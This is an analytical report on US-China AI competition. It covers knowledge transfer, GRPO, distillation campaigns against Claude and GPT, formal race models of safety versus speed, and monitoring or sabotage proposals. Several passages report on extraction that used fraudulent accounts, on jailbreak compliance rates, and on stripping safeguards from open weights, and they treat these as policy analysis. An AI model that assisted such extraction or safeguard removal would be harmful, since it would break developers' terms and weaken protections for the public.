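### What outsiders can learn

Each public source reveals part of a rival's work:

| Source | What outsiders can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The method, the reported results and sometimes the compute | Training data, most failed experiments, practical details |
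| Open-weight model | Exact size and design, and performance on any test | Training data, amount of training, chips used |
| Job move | What skills the new employer wants | What the person tells new colleagues |
| Building site | Power, cooling and the likely number of chips | Who uses the chips and for what |

Papers are most valuable to a rival when they cover failures. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked: scoring each step of a solution separately, and searching through possible solutions as a chess program searches through moves. A reader with few chips could avoid using any on those experiments. Publishing failures is unusual because journals and company publicity both favour success.

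A released model lets outsiders check many of the developer's claims, but not how much compute was used to train it. Anyone can see how many parameters Kimi K3 uses for each token, but plausible estimates of its training compute differ by a factor of two because Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained the model on.

Researchers know things that their papers leave out, such as which settings made a large training run fail. In December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher known for work on AI agents, as its chief AI scientist. Outsiders could infer that Tencent wanted better agents, but not what Yao had learned at OpenAI or how much of it confidentiality rules allowed him to use. China has recruited scientists from abroad for decades. According to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a programme begun in 2006 aimed to bring in 1,000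 foreign experts from the world's top 100 universities and research institutes.

Construction gives the earliest warning, since a large data centre takes about two years to build, but it is also the least specific. The highest plausible estimate of the compute at Huawei's Horinger site is about four times the lowest, and satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a model or serving bank customers.

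### The path of one training method

The method known as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) went from China to the United States through published work, and it began as an improvement on an American idea. In 2017 OpenAI researchers published PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a way of training a model with rewards. PPO strengthens an answer according to how far it exceeds expectations:

advantage = r − V

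Here r is the reward for the answer and V is the reward that a second network, the critic, predicted. For language models the critic is often as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and compute.

DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024 in a paper on a small mathematics model. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, as K2 Think's scoring rule does. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it had trained with GRPO at a much larger scale.

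By April, Nvidia had used GRPO to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an open-weight model with 253 billion parameters based on Meta's Llama. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A critic of the same size would have needed another 506 gigabytes for its parameters alone, at 16 bits each. Nvidia reported 76 percent on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. The score cannot be attributed to GRPO alone, because Nvidia had first trained the model partly on R1's solutions.

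Nvidia's model appeared 14 months after the GRPO paper but less than three months after R1. The paper had already explained the method. R1 added evidence that it worked in a very large model, and that kind of evidence takes the most compute to produce.

### How openness is changing

Leading American laboratories publish less than they used to. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training compute, citing competition and safety. The Washington Times reported that in May 2023, Google DeepMind researchers privately told members of Congress that they worried about China using their work for military purposes. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun delaying important papers on generative AI by six months. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, but its best models remain closed.

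American and Chinese scientists still work together a great deal. *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025), by Strider Technologies, which sells services that detect such connections, counts more than 100,000 instances since 2017 in which researchers at American organisations collaborated with Chinese military research institutes, with only a modest decline after 2019. The figure covers all of science and engineering, so it doesn't measure how much AI knowledge the two countries exchange.

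Outside analysts may find it easier to test a Chinese AI model than to find out who paid for it, because China shares its models openly but increasingly restricts access to its records. The State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and Chinese laboratories have published most of the strongest open-weight models. But in April 2023 the government restricted foreign access to CNKI, the country's main database of academic papers, and police have raided foreign consultancies that collect business information.

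Chinese models may also become less open. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing did restrict access, CAISI would lose its easiest way of testing those models.

### Arguments over publishing less

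The argument for publishing less is that a follower gets the results of expensive experiments for free. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on what delay could achieve. Suppose that American laboratories produced all of the field's efficiency gains, 2.7-fold a year on Ho and colleagues' estimate, and kept each one secret for six months. A Chinese developer would then lack a factor of 2.7^0.5, or 1.64. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 12-fold, so the delay would cost the follower:

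ln 1.64 ÷ ln 12.15 = 0.2 years

That is about ten weeks, or about 16 weeks using Ho's later guess of tenfold efficiency gains a year. The real effect would be smaller, because Chinese laboratories discover many methods themselves and learn others from people who change jobs.

Open weights raise a separate concern about misuse. The House committee reports that anyone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. This is a reason to be careful about releasing weights, but it hardly applies to publishing a paper on more efficient attention.

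Secrecy also has disadvantages for the country that chooses it. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, argues that broad barriers would weaken American leadership in science, and that the United States should protect that leadership through engagement. China's controls already make foreign researchers hesitant to work there, which gives the United States an advantage it could lose by adopting similar controls. Under secrecy, American developers would also miss improvements that others make to their ideas, such as DeepSeek's improvements to PPO. Hannas and Chang, who take Chinese collection seriously, recommended better monitoring, more immigration of AI researchers and more spending on American science.

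Laboratories that are behind have less reason to keep their research secret. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology is changing quickly. Publication has brought Chinese laboratories users, recruits and improvements from abroad, and while they were behind they had few secrets that American laboratories needed. They would have more to lose by publishing if they reached the frontier.

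Delaying publication is easiest to justify for the details of large training runs, which are expensive to discover and useful mainly to the few developers able to repeat them. It is hardest to justify for evaluations of Chinese models, because withholding them denies very little to China, whose laboratories can test their own models, and leaves American companies and legislators knowing less about the models they are using.

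## Learning from a rival's model by distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. American laboratories and three US agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this with American models on a very large scale. Distillation probably shortens China's lag by three or four months, about a third of the difference between the lag predicted from compute alone and the lag analysts measure.

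### Probabilities and written answers

To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, z, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(z_u ÷ τ)

Here v is one token and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The temperature, τ, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the differences among unlikely tokens easier to learn from. In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns by reducing this loss:

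loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × ln p_student(v)

The loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. Suppose the text so far is "Take this medicine with" and the teacher gives "food" 60 percent, "water" 30 percent and "milk" 8 percent. The student learns from this one example that "water" is also a likely continuation and "milk" a less likely one.

Customers of a closed model usually receive only its written answers. The loss then becomes −ln p_student(y), where y is the token the teacher wrote, as in ordinary training on human text. A student trained on an answer containing "food" learns nothing about "water" until another answer contains it. The student would need about 84 answers (0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05²) to estimate the 30 percent probability with a standard error of five points. Full probabilities are therefore mainly useful to a company that distils its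 own model, or to anyone with an open-weight teacher.

A student model can still learn a great deal from a teacher model's written answers if they contain worked solutions. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new problems for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

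### Permitted and forbidden uses

Developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones. They may also authorise others to do so, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Some open-weight licences allow distillation outright. Nvidia needed no special permission to train a model on the solutions of DeepSeek's R1 because R1's licence allows it. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

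OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. A developer that ignores such terms breaks a contract, but it is less clear whether it breaks a law. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation itself is not illegal. However, a US House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used "unlawful model distillation techniques" to create R1 (Mahmood, 2026).

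Some Chinese organisations write openly about training on the outputs of American AI models. Reuters found evidence of this in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne carried the findings in November in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has given the most detailed figures. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

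| Anthropic's disclosure | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | about 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | more than 23 million |

The February campaigns involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The June figure comes from a letter to US senators and White House officials. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators focused on software engineering and on tasks in which Claude works as an agent. The September figure for Moonshot may include some of the exchanges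 from February.

In February, OpenAI wrote to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said in September that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Google described a much smaller case, involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model (Lawfare).

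Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, outsiders cannot inspect either accuser's logs, and Anthropic campaigns for export controls. But Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that other companies saw some of the same operators on their own systems. The counts are probably roughly right, though they don't show how many of the answers were used to train a released model.

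### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory numbered AA26-251A. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

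The advisory says Moonshot used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that MiniMax used reasoning and programming data from Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model. StepFun allegedly wanted better programming and agent skills for its Step 4 model. Alibaba allegedly wanted help with customer service dialogue and image creation, among other things.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. Three came out in August or September 2025, after the supposed distillation period. The list could describe training data for later updates of V3 and R1, but it cannot explain how DeepSeek built the original versions.

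Some of the other entries are also weaker than they look. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence allows training on its outputs. Fable 5 was only weeks old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced little more than the final stage of K3's training.

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the core of the strategy. But if each of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic tied to Moonshot produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 46 billion, or 0.3 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. Distilled answers cannot replace pre-training, but they could supply most of the examples in post-training, which needs far less data. DeepSeek, for instance, used about 800,000 examples for one stage of R1's post-training.

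### China's reply

China's foreign ministry called the advisory's accusations "groundless". It had responded similarly in June, when reporters asked about American plans to blacklist DeepSeek. Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian urged Washington to stop "politicizing, instrumentalizing and weaponizing" trade and technology, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

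DeepSeek partly addressed the question a year before the advisory, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The company said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to V3's pre-training data, although some web pages in that data contained answers from OpenAI's models. This statement does not cover what DeepSeek used in post-training. Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about distillation and delays in November.

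### What experiments have measured

Experiments with small models show large gains from a strong teacher:

| Experiment | Test | Without the teacher | With the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2 billion parameters, full probabilities | Average of three benchmarks | 60.3 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek, 32 billion parameters, 800,000 written examples | AIME 2024 mathematics | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Stanford and others, 32 billion parameters, 1,000 worked solutions | AIME 2024 mathematics | 26.7% | 50.0% |

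Google ran its test in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. It trained two models on the same 500 billion tokens, but only one learned from a teacher's probabilities, so the difference in their results comes from those probabilities. DeepSeek's test is the most relevant to the dispute because it compared distillation with the main alternative. One copy of Alibaba's Qwen was trained to reason through long reinforcement learning, and a second copy was trained to imitate R1's solutions. The second copy did much better and took less compute to train.

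The third experiment, s1, used solutions from a Gemini model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. The gain on AIME, which has only 30 problems, was seven more correct answers, but a similar gain would have been very hard to get for $14 by any other method.

All three students were much weaker than their teachers. A developer close to the frontier has less to gain from distillation, since its own model can already solve most of the problems the teacher can. DeepSeek concluded from its experiment that distillation is economical, but that going beyond the frontier may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

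A student model can also copy its teacher's style without gaining its ability. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students hardly improved on tests of skills that the copied answers did not cover. The researchers found that using a better base model helped more than adding more answers.

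Long tasks are harder to learn by imitation because mistakes accumulate. A teacher model that gets each step right 99.5 percent of the time completes a 32-step task in 85 percent of attempts, but a student that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes it in only 52 percent. The teacher's answers also rarely show how to recover from errors that only the student makes. A student can learn to recover by practising with automatic checks, but this takes more compute than copying.

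Hacking skills should transfer particularly badly through distillation, because American laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Consistent with this, Kimi K3 did well at building web pages but never gained full control of a target in the joint British and American cyber test. The result is only weak evidence about distillation, because Chinese developers may also have put less effort into hacking. They could have reached near parity in competition mathematics without distillation, since a computer can check the answers. DeepSeek raised the AIME 2024 score of an early version of R1 from 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent by rewarding correct answers alone.

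### How much of the lag distillation explains

With a tenth of the American developers' compute, Chinese developers should be about 18 months behind if compute were the only factor. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months, which leaves a difference of 11 months to explain.

Methods that both sides learn and use account for much of this. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, these shared methods shorten the expected lag to about 11 months, which leaves four months to be explained by distillation and all other causes together. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, shared methods leave nothing to be explained by distillation. But Chinese developers probably learn new methods with some delay, in which case distillation would account for more.

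DeepSeek's researchers forecast in October that the lag would be nine months without distillation. This gives a second estimate, because it implies that they thought distillation shortened the lag by three to six months. The forecast was informal, but the researchers knew how DeepSeek trained its models.

Both estimates are consistent with a gain of three or four months. A developer would need roughly 50 to 65 percent more compute to gain that much time from compute alone. This is a substantial advantage, but much smaller than the fourfold difference between the compute Chinese developers have and the compute one would infer from their results.

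Developers' success also does not closely match how much they distill. By February, Anthropic had counted almost 90 times as many exchanges from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet CAISI rated a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, as the most capable Chinese model it had tested by May. DeepSeek may have relied more on other American models. Developers in Europe and India can also buy access to Claude and GPT, but they are much further behind, so access to a good teacher model is not enough. A developer also needs a strong base model, which takes skilled engineers and a large training run.

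Analysts who emphasise efficiency, such as Brendan Burke, therefore have a point. For example, The Business Times reports that in November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion. But efficiency and distillation overlap as explanations, because distilled data can make an efficient design look better than it is.

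Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. This is doubtful for simple imitation. Training a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on 46 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, or about 32,000 H800-hours at a quarter of peak speed, which would cost about $64,000 at $2 an hour. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning and for training the base model, which both need much more compute.

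### American countermeasures

Anthropic says it has built systems to detect distillation, tightened its checks on some types of account and begun sharing information with other laboratories and cloud companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The agencies' advisory also recommends detection and information sharing, and suggests subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Any company that does this will need to identify distillers accurately, because a customer it wrongly suspects could get worse answers without knowing it.

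The U.S. government has mostly offered information and warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. Kratsios promised that the government would tell American companies about such campaigns, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare dismissed the memo as "a little governmental fist-shaking".

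A government panel approved a stronger measure, adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Just Security has published a proposal to escalate in stages, using the Entity List and new sanctions, on the grounds that companies' technical defences have not been enough. The Commerce Department did blacklist an Alibaba subsidiary in November, but for suspected diversion of chips, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*.

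The companies' safeguards seem to be having some effect. One person familiar with Z.ai told Reuters that the safeguards were partly responsible for the delay to GLM-5.5, and another source said they had slowed Moonshot's work. The rule on renting chips abroad is a less likely reason for Z.ai missing its original date, because it took effect only on 19 November and the company had planned to release the model that month. The rule could still delay the release further. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model behind GLM-5.4, so ordinary engineering problems could account for some of the delay.

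Other Chinese companies are slowing down for reasons that may have little to do with distillation. Tencent has also delayed its next model, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research, who blames the chip controls for the slowdown.

Moonshot has responded to the safeguards by turning to Google's and Meta's models, according to Constantin's account of the Reuters report. As long as some strong American models remain easy to distil, Chinese developers who can no longer distil OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lose only the difference in quality between those models and the best one still available. All the leading American developers would have to protect their models about equally well to cause the nine-month lag that DeepSeek's researchers feared.

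## How knowing a rival's position changes the speed of development

Watching a competitor can make a country speed up, take more risks or relax, depending mainly on how close it thinks the competitor is. Game theory models have produced all three results. In practice, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 changed what American officials said more than what companies built, because most of the spending and many of the restrictions were already planned.

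### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If µ is large, ability usually decides the race and cutting corners on safety gains little.

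If two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety, so the risk of disaster is zero. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that lowered its safety to 0.9 would win about 54.9 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to 0.9 × 0.549 = 0.494.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + e), or half its capability in this example. Weak teams take risks because they would otherwise probably lose. The risk of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs of teams, is 33 percent.

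If both capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap between them, Δ. The weaker team can win only by lowering its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. That would give it a payoff of about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The leader can afford to be careful only up to the point where these are equal:

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ ÷ e (up to a maximum of 1)

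Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. When capabilities are private, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the risk is 25 percent. When they are public, it chooses 0.3, and the risk is 70 percent. But if the weaker team's capability is only 0.4, making capabilities public leads the leader to choose complete safety, and the risk falls from 25 percent to zero. Across all pairs of capabilities, public information raises the average risk to 42 percent, because it adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones.

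The formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities increases the danger. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always the safest. But when enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking (low µ), teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

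### Races that luck can decide

The better team always wins in that model, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let luck play a part:

P(i wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m(k_i − k_j)))

In this model, k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A state with an advantage of 0.3 in k wins 57 percent of the time if m is 1 and 95 percent of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong's model.

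When m is low, cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances, so even close rivals stay careful. Public information about rivals' positions then makes the race safer, because a state that learns it is far behind has no reason to cut corners. When m is high, close rivals who can see each other's positions sacrifice safety to get ahead. In one example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous condition once m passes 6.

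The two papers therefore disagree about disclosure mainly because they make different assumptions about luck. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that m is hard to measure and suggest using the participants' own confidence as a guide. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans became more secretive and took more risks.

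By that standard, AI is probably becoming more decisive, since developers are confident that more compute will produce better models. But the prize is less clear than in either theoretical model. A Chinese laboratory seven months behind still gets customers, and nobody has won the race outright by releasing the best model.

Both models also fix each side's capability in advance, so they can show a country reacting to a rival by taking more risks but not by spending more money, which is the more common reaction.

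### The missile gap

In October 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961, the government learned that the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

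Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile gap to show how secrecy can backfire. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to give up, but because they could not see his arsenal, they assumed they were behind and built faster. If his claims had been true and he had proved them, the Americans might have held back. Revealing that he had only four missiles might also have prevented the race.

But the same figures suggest that better information might not have been enough. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it built about 96 percent of them after learning that it was ahead. Some were already on order, but Kennedy could have cancelled them. The Manhattan Project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, also continued after Germany was clearly losing. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the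 bomb".

Mistakes about a rival's open-weight AI models are easier to correct than the mistaken belief in a missile gap, which lasted about four years. The British and American testing institutes showed within a week of Kimi K3's announcement that the model was well behind in hacking. Mistakes about a model that a rival keeps secret are harder to correct.

### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

Many commentators called the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. Fist (2025), of the Institute for Progress, told a House committee that the comparison was misleading because Sputnik was a leap ahead, while DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from about eight months earlier and relied on American chips. He was more worried that officials in Washington had been surprised, since DeepSeek had published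 its research. Officials had no analysis of their own, so at first they had to rely on DeepSeek's account of what its models could do.

Stargate, the largest investment announced that month, was not a response to R1. President Trump presented it on 21 January, one day after DeepSeek released the model. Microsoft had announced more than two weeks before the release that it planned to spend $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did promise on 27 January to "pull up some releases". The company released o3-mini four days later, but it had said in December that the model would be ready around the end of January.

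Australia and Taiwan soon banned DeepSeek from government devices. The American government considered going further, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). During 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. Security officials considered an advisory against using the models, and the White House considered making American companies that host them liable for security breaches. Officials who did not want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four measures.

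Of American policies, the April 2025 licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip is the most likely to have been a response to R1. It extended export controls dating from 2022, and in July the government told Nvidia it would grant the licences.

### The reaction to Kimi K3

In July 2026, the day after Kimi K3 was announced, David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, warned that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reads this as a reply to Anthropic, which had proposed in June letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. A rival's success thus became an argument against safety rules, as the race models would predict when a rival looks close.

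Other officials wanted to punish Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused it of distilling Claude Fable 5 but presented no evidence that Kimi K3 contained Fable 5's outputs (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). Moonshot denied distilling the model, according to Just Security. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET).

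Most of the measures under discussion were older than Kimi K3:

| Measure | After Kimi K3 | Before Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Action against distillation | Threats of sanctions in July | White House memo in April 2026 |
| Blacklisting Chinese laboratories | Under discussion again in July | Discussed in 2025; a panel approved it by June 2026, but the administration held off |
| Discouraging the use of Chinese models | Proposals revived in July | Proposed and dropped in 2025 |
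| Government testing of American models | Voluntary framework in August | Executive order of 2 June 2026 |

Kimi K3 changed American safety policy very little. A Fudan University review of American AI policy says the June order had already set up a voluntary system for assessing frontier models' hacking abilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the August framework lets companies submit closed models before release and does not restrict open models that are already public. Sacks got the light regulation he wanted, but the government had chosen a voluntary approach six weeks before Kimi K3 appeared.

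Kimi K3 probably helped revive the proposals against Chinese models, but Axios also credits new fears about cybersecurity and the departure of officials who had opposed restrictions, including Sriram Krishnan. Business interests worked against the proposals. Nvidia profits when more people run models, and Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that excellent open-source models "should be used". Relations with Beijing also mattered. Before Kimi K3's release, Kyle Chan told PBS that Trump might not want to upset President Xi with a crackdown on distillation.

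There is little sign that Kimi K3 made American laboratories build faster. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when it came out. Any large data centre that opened in the following months had been started long before. Competition could still have shortened safety testing or brought releases forward by a few weeks, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

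China has had similar alarms. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. In August, a Hoover Institution news digest (2026) listed a Bloomberg report that China was growing more anxious about Mythos before a Trump-Xi meeting. Chinese developers were already short of chips, so alarm alone was not enough for them to train larger models.

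### Widening the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should try to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing chip controls, closing off rented compute and stopping distillation. The company expects that a close race would push laboratories to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also worries that Chinese laboratories take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a CAISI test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

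A lead at the upper end of that range would be hard to get from chips alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give America about 11 times China's compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and both sides share efficiency gains of 2.7-fold, effective compute grows about 12-fold, and an 11-fold advantage is worth:

ln 11 ÷ ln 12.15 = 0.96 years

An 11-fold compute advantage over China gives a lead of about 11.5 months. Each year of lead takes 12.15 times as much compute, so a 24-month lead would take almost 150 times China's compute (12.15²). If China learned none of the new methods, the same 11-fold advantage would give a 19-month lead, but keeping so many methods secret is unrealistic.

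The main objection is that American laboratories also race each other. If Anthropic were two weeks behind OpenAI, OpenAI would have little reason to delay a model, even with China two years behind. Anthropic replies that a lead gives the government room to set rules for every American laboratory, such as the one Anthropic has proposed for blocking unsafe releases. This is a good argument for a lead combined with regulation, but a government with a lead might not regulate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors.

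Efforts to hold China back could worsen relations, which matters for safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of risky technologies, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

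### Watching each other

Another approach is for each side to watch the other closely enough to deter it or to enforce an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. The threat works only if states can recognise such an attempt in time.

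Rivals could also use monitoring cooperatively, as part of an agreement. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar trade, giving states that forgo nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology.

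Monitoring could make both sides reckless by revealing that the race is close, as Armstrong's model predicts. Its findings could also be wrong. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but they give only a rough idea of its compute and cannot show a better training method. A state that threatened sabotage on such evidence might attack an ordinary commercial project.

Supporters of monitoring can reply that China and the United States already watch each other, so the choice is between good and bad information. Monitoring under an agreement would also come with limits on what each side does, which neither race model includes. This makes monitoring more promising as part of an agreement than as a basis for sabotage. However, the dispute over Kimi K3 has made an agreement harder to reach. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) links the accusations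 in that dispute to rising tension between the two countries.

### Refusing to race

Some critics want to stop treating AI as a race. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one country's sensible precaution can look like aggression to another, and that generals, intelligence analysts and scientists in the same government may read the same evidence differently. Collecting more information does not solve this problem if each side interprets what it learns as a threat.

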